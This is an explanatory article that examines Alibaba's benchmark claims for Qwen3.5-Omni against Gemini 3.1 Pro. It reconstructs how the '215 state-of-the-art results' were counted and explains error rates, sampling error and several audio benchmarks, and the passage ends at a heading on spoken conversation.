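# Qwen3.5-Omni's benchmark results against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro

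## What did Alibaba announce, and which models were compared?

Qwen3.5-Omni is an omnimodal AI model, which means it takes in text, images, sound and video together and answers in text or speech. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released it on 30 March 2026 and compared it mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released the month before. The comparison uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items (such as questions about recordings) with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

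The headline claim in the March announcement was that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the largest version, had set a new state of the art on 215 audio and audio-visual subtasks, according to The Decoder's article *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video without anyone*. Most of these subtasks are scores for one language or one pair of languages. "State of the art" means the best known result, but in practice it means the best among the systems that a team includes in its table.

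The team claimed that Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in general audio understanding, reasoning, speech recognition (turning speech into text), speech translation (turning speech into text in another language) and dialogue. It claimed only that Plus matched Gemini in audio-visual understanding, which requires a model to use sound and picture together. The charts published with the announcement are consistent with that second claim, as Plus led on three of the five audio-visual benchmarks and Gemini led on the other two.

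In April the team published the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which has the full tables. In the abstract, the team says Plus beats Gemini in "key audio tasks", which allows for audio tasks where Gemini does better. The introduction lists the same five areas as the March announcement without that qualifier, a slightly broader claim that is harder to defend.

Press coverage added no independent measurements. eWeek's *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba’s Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet* called the claims bold and said the numbers supported them, but those numbers came from Alibaba.

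The team had made a similar announcement six months earlier, in September 2025, for the previous model, Qwen3-Omni. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) claimed state-of-the-art performance in text, images, audio and video, without doing worse than Qwen models of the same size that handle only one of these. Qwen3-Omni had the best overall result on 22 of 36 audio and audio-visual benchmarks. The Decoder gives 32 of 36, which counts only comparisons with open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The 215 results claimed for Qwen3.5-Omni come without a total and mix whole benchmarks with subtasks, so comparing that figure with the earlier 22 is a poor way to judge how much the model improved.

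### Qwen3.5-Omni

In March the team announced three versions, Plus, Flash and Light. The technical report covers only Plus and Flash, and Alibaba Cloud's current documentation, *Omni-modal overview*, doesn't list Light either. The 215 results are for Plus only. The team says the model has "hundreds of billions of parameters" (weights) and was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, along with text and images. It recognizes speech in 113 languages and dialects and produces speech in 36.

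Both versions accept up to 256,000 tokens at once, a limit called the context window. Tokens are the small units into which a model cuts its input. The team says this is enough for more than ten hours of audio. That is roughly consistent with the model's rate of 6.25 tokens per second of sound, at which ten hours take up 225,000 tokens. Alibaba Cloud, however, limits customers to three hours of audio per request. Video fills the window much faster, with a stated limit of about 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second.

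The model has two main parts, the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker works out the answer and writes it as text. One encoder turns images and video frames into a form the Thinker can process, and a second does the same for sound, with one unit for every 160 milliseconds. The model then interleaves the two streams in order of time, so that the sound of a door slamming sits next to the frame that shows it. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says that the older Qwen3-Omni marked time only through the position numbers attached to each piece of input, which became too sparse to learn from on long videos. Qwen3.5-Omni also receives the time in seconds as ordinary text.

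The Talker voices the answer. It takes the Thinker's text and some of its internal representations and predicts a sequence of sound codes, which another component converts into a waveform piece by piece. Speech can therefore start before the Thinker has finished generating the text. For a single user, the team calculates a delay between a spoken input and the first sound of 435 milliseconds for Plus and 235 for Flash. Text and speech tokens run at different rates, which led earlier systems to skip words and garble numbers. The team's remedy, ARIA, limits how far speech can run ahead of text by requiring that, at every point in a reply, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far not exceed the ratio for the whole reply.

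The Thinker matters far more for the comparison with Gemini, because tests of recognition, translation and question answering measure written output. A model could score well on all of them and still have an unpleasant voice.

Alibaba offers the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to Alibaba's servers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni*, a documentation page last updated on 31 March 2026, has example code that calls the Plus version. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-Omni, but The Decoder found neither weights nor a licence for the new model. Outsiders can rerun the tests through the API, but they cannot check that they are using the same model the team measured, and Alibaba could change or withdraw it.

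Alibaba released a newer model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, on 18 September 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) says Alibaba reported an average score more than 26% higher than that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus over 30 evaluations. *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), compares the new model with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rather than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports Alibaba's model ahead on audio overall and close on audio-visual tasks, nearly the same pattern as in March. Alibaba Cloud now recommends the newer model for understanding audio and video, and keeps Qwen3.5-Omni for jobs such as producing spoken replies to uploaded files. The March results therefore compare two models from early 2026 and do not show which company leads today.

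### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, according to LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Google DeepMind's model card, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), is dated the same month and describes what the model does and how it performed in tests. Google built the model on its earlier Gemini 3 Pro and first offered it as a preview. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and its context window of up to a million tokens is about four times that of Qwen3.5-Omni.

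Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs only text. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, lists audio generation as unsupported, along with the Live API, Google's interface for real-time conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore has no counterpart to the Talker. The Qwen team's claim to lead in dialogue is based on what the two models answer to a spoken request, with Gemini answering in text. The team compared voice quality with other models, which The Decoder lists as ElevenLabs, GPT-Audio, Minimax and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

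Unlike Qwen3.5-Omni, Gemini 3.1 Pro can reason at length before it replies. Users can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* says these levels range from quick replies to several minutes of work on a hard problem. Alibaba Cloud lists thinking as unsupported for every version of Qwen3.5-Omni. More reasoning often helps on difficult questions, so the level the Qwen team chose for Gemini could have affected its scores.

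Google's own figures are little help in checking those scores. Google DeepMind's model card lists results on 16 benchmarks, all with reasoning set to high, covering areas such as science questions, coding, web search, office tasks and long documents. None of them tests audio, speech or video. The closest is MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.5%. Google DeepMind refers readers to a separate methodology page for additional benchmarks. The Qwen team's audio scores for Gemini may be correct, but if the team made a mistake in running the model, such as using a badly worded prompt or an unsuitable setting, the model card has no audio results that would reveal it.

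### Error rates and sampling error

Speech recognition has its own measure, the word error rate (WER), and lower is better. A program lines up the model's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that separates the two. There are three kinds of change: a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution, S), a missing word (a deletion, D) and an extra word (an insertion, I). With N words in the correct transcript,

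WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a speaker says "the train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon" and the model writes "the train to Leeds leaves platform five at noon today". The model has dropped "from", replaced "nine" with "five" and added "today". That is three errors for ten spoken words, a WER of 30%. All three errors count equally, although only the wrong platform number would make someone miss the train. For a whole benchmark, researchers usually divide the total errors by the total number of spoken words, so long recordings count more than short ones.

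WER can exceed 100% because N counts only the words in the correct transcript, while the model can insert any number of extra words. If it transcribes all ten words of a recording correctly but adds eleven more, the WER is 11/10, or 110%. Speech models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over, and a few such recordings can greatly raise the average. A very high WER in one language may come from a few recordings with this repetition rather than from consistent mishearing.

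Chinese and some other languages put no spaces between words, so a program would have to decide where each word ends before it could count word errors. Researchers instead use the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters. The sentence 今天天气很好 ("the weather is nice today") has six characters, so one wrong character gives a CER of 1/6, about 17%. The same error would give a WER of 25% if the program splits the sentence into four words, or 33% if it splits it into three. A Chinese CER therefore can't be compared directly with an English WER, but either metric can be used to compare two models on the same recordings.

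Most of the tests of understanding report accuracy instead, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Such a score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test, and another set of the same kind would have given a slightly different one. This uncertainty is the sampling error. If the accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error, the usual measure of its size, is

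√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 82% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the true figure lies within two standard errors of the score, or roughly between 79.6% and 84.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The gap between two models' scores has its own standard error. If two models scored 82% and 81% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.7 points, larger than the gap itself. On a benchmark, both models answer the same questions, so only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If there are 100 such questions among the 1,000, and the first model is right on 55 and the second on 45, the gap is still one point but its standard error falls to about 1.0, which is still too large to say which model is better.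 This calculation requires question-by-question results, which a table of total scores does not include.

The accuracy formula does not apply to word error rates (WER) because words in one recording share a speaker, a microphone and room noise, so their errors cluster. As a result, 10,000 words from 50 speakers provide much less information than 10,000 words from 5,000 speakers. Researchers usually draw whole recordings at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recompute the WER, and do this many times to see how much it varies.

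## How is the figure of 215 counted?

The 215 results fall into five groups: 3 audio-visual benchmarks, 5 audio benchmarks, 8 speech recognition benchmarks, 156 language-specific translation tasks and 43 language-specific recognition tasks. The Decoder attributes these numbers to the Qwen team. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists the same five groups but does not give the number of results in each.

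The two language-specific groups account for 199 of the 215 results (93%), all from one dataset, FLEURS. It contains recordings of the same sentences read aloud in about 100 languages, along with the written text in each language. The Qwen team used it to test speech recognition, with one score per language, and translation, with one score per direction, so translating English speech into Thai text and Thai speech into English text counts as two results.

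eWeek and a subheading in The Decoder both refer to 215 benchmarks, but the results come from only about 15 if each dataset counts once. eWeek also describes translation tasks "spanning 156 language pairs". That figure appears to be the number of translation directions in which Plus won, and the team tested many more.

### Rebuilding the count from the tables

The technical report does not list the 215 results, so the following is a reconstruction, made by comparing Plus with Gemini 3.1 Pro in each table and looking for a way of counting that gives the announced numbers. The tables appeared in April, after the announcement, and some scores could have changed in between. However, the scores for the two models that The Decoder took from the announcement all match the later tables.

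The audio-visual group is the easiest to count. It has eight benchmarks, and Plus led on three: DailyOmni (questions about everyday videos), Qualcomm IVD (spoken questions about what a camera shows) and Omni-Cloze (detailed descriptions of videos). Gemini led on the other five.

The eight recognition benchmarks match the eight recognition rows in the main audio table, and Plus had the lower error rate in all of them. Two rows cover Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, one for Chinese varieties and one for English. The others are LibriSpeech (English audiobooks), WenetSpeech (Mandarin), KeSpeech (Mandarin and its dialects), two sets of Chinese singing called MIR-1K and Opencpop, and the average over 60 FLEURS languages. This average counts FLEURS a second time. Plus gets one win for the average and 43 more for individual languages within it, which brings the FLEURS share to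 200 of the 215.

The five audio benchmarks are less certain. They are probably MMAU and MMSU (questions about sounds and speech), RUL-MuchoMusic (questions about music), SongFormBench (dividing songs into parts such as verse and chorus) and VoiceBench (spoken requests to an assistant). The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* names only these five in its text as the audio tests on which Plus was ahead. But SongFormBench has two rows in the table, one for each of its datasets, so counting rows would give six wins. The team could also have reached five by counting both rows and leaving out VoiceBench, though that would be odd for a team that claims a lead in dialogue.

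The table of recognition results by language covers 60 languages. Gemini has the lower error rate in 17 of them. The other 43 include a tie in Belarusian, where both models have an error rate of 6.7%. Either the team counted the tie as a win for Plus, or Plus was slightly ahead before rounding.

Translation takes more work. The team tested speech in English and in Chinese into 58 other languages each, and speech in 58 other languages into each of the two. That makes 232 scores per model. Chinese into English and English into Chinese each appear twice, so there are 230 distinct directions. Plus beat Gemini in:

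- 47 of 58 directions from English
- 56 of 58 from Chinese
- 33 of 58 into English
- 21 of 58 into Chinese

These add up to 157, or 155 without the two repeats. They leave out Macedonian into English and English into Macedonian, so the full number of wins is between 155 and 157, which is consistent with the announced 156. Counting the five ties would bring the total to at least 160, so the team seems not to have counted ties in translation.

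| Group | Announced results | Tests against Gemini 3.1 Pro | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual benchmarks | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Audio and dialogue benchmarks | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Recognition benchmarks | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Translation directions (FLEURS) | 156 | 230 | 68% |
| Recognition by language (FLEURS) | 43 | 60 | 72% |
| Total | 215 | 315 | 68% |

The fit is good enough to make it fairly clear that the 215 are the tests on which Plus did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact total of 315 depends on small choices, such as whether SongFormBench counts as one test or two.

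### The missing total

On this reconstruction, Plus failed to beat Gemini on about 100 tests, which readers could not have known from the announcement. The abstract of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says that Plus "achieves SOTA results across 215" subtasks and benchmarks, which could easily suggest that the team ran 215 tests and Plus came first in all of them. The reconstruction instead has Plus winning about two thirds of the tests, which is still a strong result against a leading model.

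The groups also contribute unevenly to the total. Plus won every recognition benchmark in the main table, but it won only three of the eight audio-visual ones. If it had lost all eight, the total would have fallen from 215 to 212.

The team has been clearer elsewhere. Xu and colleagues gave a total for the previous model, and the technical report for Qwen3.5-Omni gives totals for speech generation, which is not part of the 215. It reports, for example, that Plus had the lowest error rate in 22 of 29 languages when imitating a speaker's voice.

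Plus beat two commercial systems, MiniMax and ElevenLabs, in 13 of those 22 languages. For the other nine, the table includes no competing system. It compares Plus's generated speech with the original human recordings by running both through a speech recognizer and counting the errors. The recognizer made fewer errors on Plus's speech, which suggests its speech is clear but doesn't show that Plus was better than any other product.

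### What "state of the art" means here

For 16 of the 215 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in the table from outside Alibaba, so "state of the art" there means that Plus beat one competitor. Other systems might do better, especially ones built only for transcription, which the main audio table leaves out. The earlier comparison by Xu and colleagues was broader because it included Seed-ASR, a dedicated speech recognition system, as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

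The FLEURS recognition table also includes two other outside models, Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's transcription model, GPT-4o-Transcribe. GPT-4o-Transcribe made fewer errors than Plus in two languages where Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its error rate was 2.6% in Chinese, against 2.9% for Plus, and 19.7% in Urdu, against about 20.5% for Plus (a figure implied by the published average). If a win required the best result in the table, the recognition count would be 41 (with the Belarusian tie) rather than 43. So the team appears to have counted wins over Gemini 3.1 Pro and called them state of the art, even where its own table has a better result.

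The translation results don't show which rule the team used, because the only other outside model in those tables, Gemini 3 Flash, doesn't beat Plus in any of the 155 directions where Plus beats Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The difference between 43 and 41 is small. The choice of competitors matters more, because each added system can only reduce the number of first places. Ranking first would be much harder in a table with five strong speech recognizers than in a table with one general model, and readers can't tell from a count of wins which kind of table was used.

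### What a count of wins can show

Wins are worth counting as well as averages because a few extreme results can dominate an average. Over the 60 FLEURS languages, Plus had an average error rate of 6.55% and Gemini 7.32%, but three languages, Tajik, Asturian and Bengali, account for about half of that gap. Plus was ahead in 42 languages, behind in 17 and level in one, so its lower average isn't just the result of Gemini doing badly in a few languages.

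A simple calculation called a sign test gives an idea of how strong such a record is. If the two models were equally good and each language were an independent coin toss, a given model would win at least 42 of the 59 languages, leaving out the tie, only about once in 1,000 tries.

Results in different languages are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Bosnian and Croatian are so similar that a model good at one will usually be good at the other. FLEURS also uses the same sentences in every language, so a sentence with a rare name or an unusual number may cause errors in many of them.

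The overlap is greater in translation. All 58 directions from English use the same English recordings, so a model that mishears a word may get it wrong in 58 translations. The same is true of the directions from Chinese. Of the 155 wins in the recount, 103 come from these two sets of recordings. The directions in each set test how well the model writes different languages, such as Thai, Polish or Swahili, but the 103 wins are far from separate pieces of evidence.

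Every win also counts the same, whatever its size. The translation scores use BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. Plus's 0.1-point lead over Gemini from Ukrainian into Chinese is far too small to mean anything, but it counts as one win, just like its 15.6-point lead from Cantonese into Chinese.

Narrow wins do not explain Plus's lead in the count. Of its 155 translation wins, 20 are by less than half a point, as are 14 of its 68 losses. Without these close results, Plus would have 135 wins and 54 losses, and its share of wins would rise slightly, from 70% to 71%.

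Large losses are a bigger problem, because a count can hide them completely. Here are five of the directions into English, with the BLEU scores from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*:

| Speech in | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 42.9 | 42.1 | Plus |
| Turkish | 40.3 | 39.5 | Plus |
| Vietnamese | 36.4 | 36.1 | Plus |
| Finnish | 36.9 | 36.7 | Plus |
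| Swahili | 35.0 | 42.6 | Gemini |
| Average | 38.3 | 39.4 | Gemini |

Plus wins four of the five by a combined 2.1 points but trails by 7.6 in Swahili, so Gemini has the better average. The effect is easy to see in these five languages, but it also appears across all 58 directions into English, where Plus wins at least 33 and has the lower average, 37.0 against 37.4. On this evidence, Plus is the better choice for someone who translates mostly from Turkish, while someone who needs acceptable results from every language has some reason to prefer Gemini.

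Finally, the count depends on how finely the team divides its tests. The Common Voice row for Chinese covers three varieties and counts as one result. SongFormBench covers two datasets, with three measures for each, and probably also counts as one. FLEURS supplies 199 results because the team counted each language and direction separately. If FLEURS instead supplied one result for recognition and one for translation, based on the overall averages, Plus would have 17 wins on 26 tests. Dividing FLEURS made the headline number more than twelve times larger but raised the share of wins only from 65% to 68%.

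## Does it understand sounds, speech and music better?

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at answering questions about music and probably slightly better at answering questions about speech. Gemini leads on questions that need several steps of reasoning, often about a mixture of sounds. On the broadest test, which covers all kinds of sound, their scores are too close to show which is better.

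The evidence comes from five benchmarks. Four consist of multiple-choice questions about recordings, and the fifth asks a model to divide songs into parts. This table has the scores on the four question sets from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, with the standard error of each gap added:

| Test | Questions | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
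| MMAU (all sounds) | 1,000 or 9,000 | 82.2% | 81.1% | +1.1 | 1.7 or 0.6 |
| MMAR (reasoning, mixed sounds) | 1,000 | 80.0% | 83.7% | −3.7 | 1.7 |
| MMSU (speech) | 5,000 | 82.8% | 81.3% | +1.5 | 0.8 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic (music) | 1,187 | 72.4% | 59.6% | +12.8 | 1.9 |

A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard errors here are calculated as if the two models answered separate sets of questions, so the true ones are probably somewhat smaller.

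### Questions about all kinds of sound

MMAU is the most widely used of these tests. Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024), in *MMAU*, collected 10,000 questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds, which last ten seconds on average. The model receives the recording, the question and a list of possible answers, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. One question asks what is happening in a recording of animals, with these options:

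- a horse is mooing and a cow is galloping
- a cat is mooing and a dog is galloping
- a horse is galloping and a cow is mooing
- a horse and a cow are both galloping

Eight university students averaged 82.2% on 1,000 of the questions, the same score as Plus.

Those 1,000 questions are a small set meant for adjusting a model's settings, and the other 9,000 are the main test. The Qwen team doesn't say in its table which set it used. Many researchers run only the small one, as in *AudioRSI* (2026), while *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) gives results for both. The Qwen team therefore more likely used the small set, but this is a guess.

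Plus's lead on the small set amounts to 11 questions. That would exceed two standard errors only if Gemini also missed nearly all of the 178 questions that Plus missed, which is implausible for two models from different companies. The same lead in percentage points would be borderline on the main test. The choice of set can also change the gap between models. Sakshi and colleagues found an older Gemini model 5.7 points ahead of an older Qwen model on the small set, but only 0.5 points ahead on the main one.

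MMAR is harder. For this benchmark, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MMAR*, wrote 1,000 questions about clips from internet videos, some of which combine speech, music and other sounds. The clips last about 20 seconds, most questions have four options, and the score is again the share of correct answers. Each question should take several steps to answer. In one, a listener hears something fall into a well and has to estimate the depth. The sound of the impact comes eight seconds after the drop, but part of that time is the sound travelling back up. If the fall takes t seconds, and sound travels at 340 metres per second, then

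depth = ½ × 9.8 × t² = 340 × (8 − t),

which gives a fall of about 7.2 seconds and a depth of about 257 metres. The right option is 200 to 300 metres. A model that forgets the sound's return trip gets 314 metres and picks the wrong one.

Gemini's 3.7-point lead on MMAR is just over two standard errors, so it is fairly secure, much more so than Plus's 1.1-point lead on MMAU. The Qwen team calls its lead on MMAU "superior performance" and its deficit on MMAR "comparable results".

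Gemini can reason at length before it answers and Plus cannot, which may explain the deficit. Ma and colleagues found that models that wrote out their reasoning did better than those that did not. However, *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the previous Qwen model, Qwen3-Omni, scored almost the same on MMAR with and without reasoning (70.3% and 69.7%). Extra reasoning may help Gemini more than it helped Qwen3-Omni, but it doesn't obviously explain the whole gap.

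Models may also have trained on some of the recordings in MMAU, which draws on 13 existing audio collections. Ma and colleagues collected new clips for MMAR to avoid this problem. If Plus had trained on more of the older recordings than Gemini, it would do relatively well on MMAU and relatively badly on MMAR, as it does in the table. The scores alone can't show whether this happened.

### Questions about speech

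MMSU, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), has 5,000 four-option questions about speech recordings that are each about seven seconds long. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The questions cover 47 tasks, many of which depend on how a person speaks as well as on the words. A model may have to detect sarcasm, compare speaking speeds or tell two similar vowels apart.

Another task concerns stress and uses sentences that professional actors recorded with the emphasis in different places. Stress can change what a sentence implies while the transcript stays the same. For example, "Anna didn't take the car" suggests that someone else took it if the stress is on "Anna", but that she took something else if the stress is on "car".

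Plus leads by 1.5 points, or 75 questions, which is almost exactly two standard errors. The lead is small, but since the two models probably find many of the same questions hard, it is more likely real than not. Both score much higher than the models Wang and colleagues tested in 2025, the best of which, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 60.7%. The human reference score is 89.7%.

In that earlier test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 76% of the reasoning questions correctly but only 46% of those about perceiving sound. People did slightly better on perception, with 91% against 87% on reasoning. The Qwen team gives only an overall score, which doesn't show whether Plus leads because it is better at perceiving sound or at reasoning about the words.

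### Answering without listening

A model can sometimes find the right option from the text alone. In the MMAU question about animals, anyone who knows that horses and cats don't moo can rule out two of the four options. In the same benchmark, Foo and colleagues found an even easier question, which asks for the source of a "moo" sound.

To test how well models can answer without hearing the audio, researchers gave eight models the questions from MMAU's small set, MMAR and a third benchmark, first with the recordings and then without them. Without the recordings, the models kept 60% to 72% of their scores on average. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because guessing among four options already gives 25%.

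On MMAU, the average fell from 68.6% to 44.6%, so the models kept about 45% of their advantage over guessing. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni fell from 77.4% to 56.6% and kept 60% of its advantage. On MMAR, the average fell from 56.5% to 34.2%. Guessing would score about 29% on MMAR because some questions have only two or three options, so the models kept less than a fifth of their advantage. MMAR is therefore the better test of listening, and Gemini leads on it.

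Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five equal pieces. Of the questions that models could answer only with audio, about 96% needed just one piece. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a long recording and connect what happens at the beginning with what happens at the end.

The eight models did not include Plus or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how much either relies on the text. Plus's small lead on MMAU could just as easily come from guessing answers from the text better as from understanding the audio better.

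The evidence for MMSU is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues added noise to the recordings, in one test as loud as the speech, and the models' scores fell only a little. They took this as a sign that the models were using the audio, but it could equally mean that the models were ignoring it. Replacing the recording with noise is a better test. Ma and colleagues did this with MMAR, and scores fell substantially, although the older Qwen2.5-Omni still did slightly better than guessing.

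The order of the options can also help a model guess the answer. In MMAU's original test set, the first option is correct 39.5% of the time and the last only 12.6%, according to *EvA* (2026). Sakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each question five times with the options in random order and taking the most frequent answer. A team that skips this step will give higher scores to models that favour the first option.

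### Questions about music

RUL-MuchoMusic is a revised version of the MuChoMusic benchmark, designed to make the answers much harder to guess from the text. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the original questions to 11 language models that cannot process sound. Eight of them scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%.

One question is about which instrument starts a piece. The options are a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model, rejected the "rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument, then correctly chose the acoustic guitar because many songs begin with one.

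Zang and colleagues kept all 1,187 questions, with their recordings and correct answers, and replaced the wrong answers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a large pool of plausible alternatives for each question. The team then showed a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the question with the correct answer and three of the alternatives, but without the music. The alternative it rated most probable advanced to the next round, until four were left. In the final test, a model answers each question four times, each time choosing from the correct answer and a different three of the four wrong ones.

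The team measured the effect with a "perceptual index", the share of a text-only model's probability that goes to wrong answers:

perceptual index = probability of the wrong answers / probability of all answers.

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, the index is 0.4. The index averaged about 0.43 for the original questions and 0.86 for the revised ones. Text-only models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing after the revision.

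Plus leads Gemini by 12.8 points on this revised test. That is more than six standard errors, too large a gap to be due to chance, and guessing from the text is also an unlikely explanation. If anything, the method should put Alibaba's models at a disadvantage, since the team chose wrong answers that misled a Qwen model. The smaller Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash scored 60.5%, about the same as Gemini.

In the other music test, SongFormBench, the model hears a song and lists its parts and their starting times, without being given answer options. For example, it might list an intro at 0:00, a verse at 0:15 and a chorus at 0:48. The other labels it can use are pre-chorus, bridge, instrumental, silence and outro. The test comes from *SongFormer* (Hao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and contains 200 songs from an existing collection, HarmonixSet, and 100 Chinese songs.

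Each result has three numbers. The first is label accuracy, the share of the song's running time to which the model gives the right label. The other two measure how well it finds the boundaries between parts, counting a boundary as correct if it lies within half a second or within three seconds of the true one. These are F-scores, which combine precision P (the share of the model's boundaries that are correct) and recall R (the share of true boundaries that it finds):

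F = 2PR / (P + R).

If a song has 10 boundaries and a model marks 12, of which 9 are correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90%, and its F-score is about 82%. Marking extra boundaries lowers precision, so a model can't score well by marking one every second.

The next table also includes two systems that Hao and colleagues tested: SongFormer, their own specialized model, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

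| Songs and measure | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | SongFormer | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmonixSet: labels | 81.1 | 75.6 | 80.7 | 74.8 |
| HarmonixSet: within 0.5 seconds | 72.9 | 46.8 | 69.6 | 42.3 |
| HarmonixSet: within 3 seconds | 85.3 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| Chinese songs: labels | 87.1 | 78.1 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Chinese songs: within 0.5 seconds | 65.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 41.2 |
| Chinese songs: within 3 seconds | 84.2 | 71.9 | 85.1 | 83.3 |

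Plus beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on all six measures, and its lead is by far the largest when changes in a song must be placed within half a second of the correct time. Gemini detects most of the changes but places them imprecisely, and its score on HarmonixSet rises by 31 points when the limit widens to three seconds. Hao and colleagues found the same weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which placed boundaries up to two seconds off. Plus may be more precise because the Qwen team inserted timestamps into its audio at random intervals.

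The sampling error depends on the number of songs because moments within one song are not independent. Even if every song scored either 0 or 100, the standard error of the half-second gap would be about 5 points for HarmonixSet and 7 for the Chinese songs. The gaps are 26.1 and 22.5 points, too large for sampling error to explain. Real scores vary much less. If they typically differed by 20 points from song to song, the standard errors would be about 2 and 3 points, and sampling error would be unlikely to explain the other four gaps either.

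The three-second results need some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on them than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.4 points on HarmonixSet and 11.4 on the Chinese songs. The newer model may be worse at this task, but the two teams also used different prompts and scoring methods. Hao and colleagues counted pre-chorus as verse, while the Qwen team used all eight labels. Plus's 12.3-point lead on the Chinese songs would shrink to 0.9 points against Gemini 2.5 Pro's result.

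SongFormer's results weaken the claim of a state-of-the-art result. It scored higher than Plus on all three measures for the Chinese songs, and Hao and colleagues had published those scores about five months before the March announcement. The differences are small and the scoring was not identical, but Plus's lead on those songs is only over Gemini. On HarmonixSet, Plus scored higher than SongFormer on all three measures.

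### Errors in the answers and the scoring

Some of the official answers in MMAU and MMAR are wrong. For *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) had people recheck MMAU's small set and MMAR, and corrected 30 answers in MMAU and 43 in MMAR. They also reworded 268 MMAU questions and 134 MMAR questions, because they needed questions that made sense without the answer options. Many of the originals may work well enough as multiple choice.

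Errors in the official answers matter most when the gap between models is small. If Plus matched the wrong official answer on six of the 30 faulty MMAU questions and Gemini gave the right one, correcting those answers would put Gemini ahead on the small set. Plus would overtake Gemini on MMAR only if the reverse happened on at least 19 of that test's 43 faulty questions, which is possible but much less likely.

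The music questions have more flaws. Zang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, check them against written descriptions of the recordings, and it flagged 201 of the 1,187 as problematic. Two have "Not specified in the description" as the correct answer, although the tested model never receives a description. Claude also flagged some good questions by mistake. Still, these flaws can hardly explain Plus's lead of about 152 questions, because Plus would have to gain that entire lead on the 201 flagged questions.

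Scoring can also shift the results by a point or more. Programs often look for the exact text of an option in a model's reply, and they may reject a correct answer in a longer sentence. Foo and colleagues found that, on 185 replies where the format made a difference, text matching agreed with human graders only 26% of the time, while a language model grader agreed 97% of the time. Plus's lead on MMAU is small enough that differences in how the two models phrase their answers could explain it.

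### A smaller model with similar scores

On 30 November 2026 Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-Jev, an audio model with open weights. It scored 79.23% on MMAU and 82.38% on MMSU, according to 凤凰网's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-Jev模型* (2026). Plus still scores higher, by 3.0 points on MMAU and 0.4 on MMSU. Gemini 3.1 Pro still has the highest MMAR score among the models discussed here, at 83.7%.

The MMAU scores may not be directly comparable. A percentage score on 1,000 questions can have at most one decimal place, so Alibaba probably got 79.23% by using the larger set this time or by averaging several results.

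The larger version of Qwen-Audio-Jev has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, while Plus has hundreds of billions in total. It takes a recording, a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a choice, a probability or a rating in a single step instead of writing an answer. This suits multiple-choice tests well, but the model can't describe a recording or hold a conversation. On MMSU it scores 1.1 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its difference from Plus is within sampling error, so a high score on that test no longer requires a large general model.

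## Is it better at spoken conversation?

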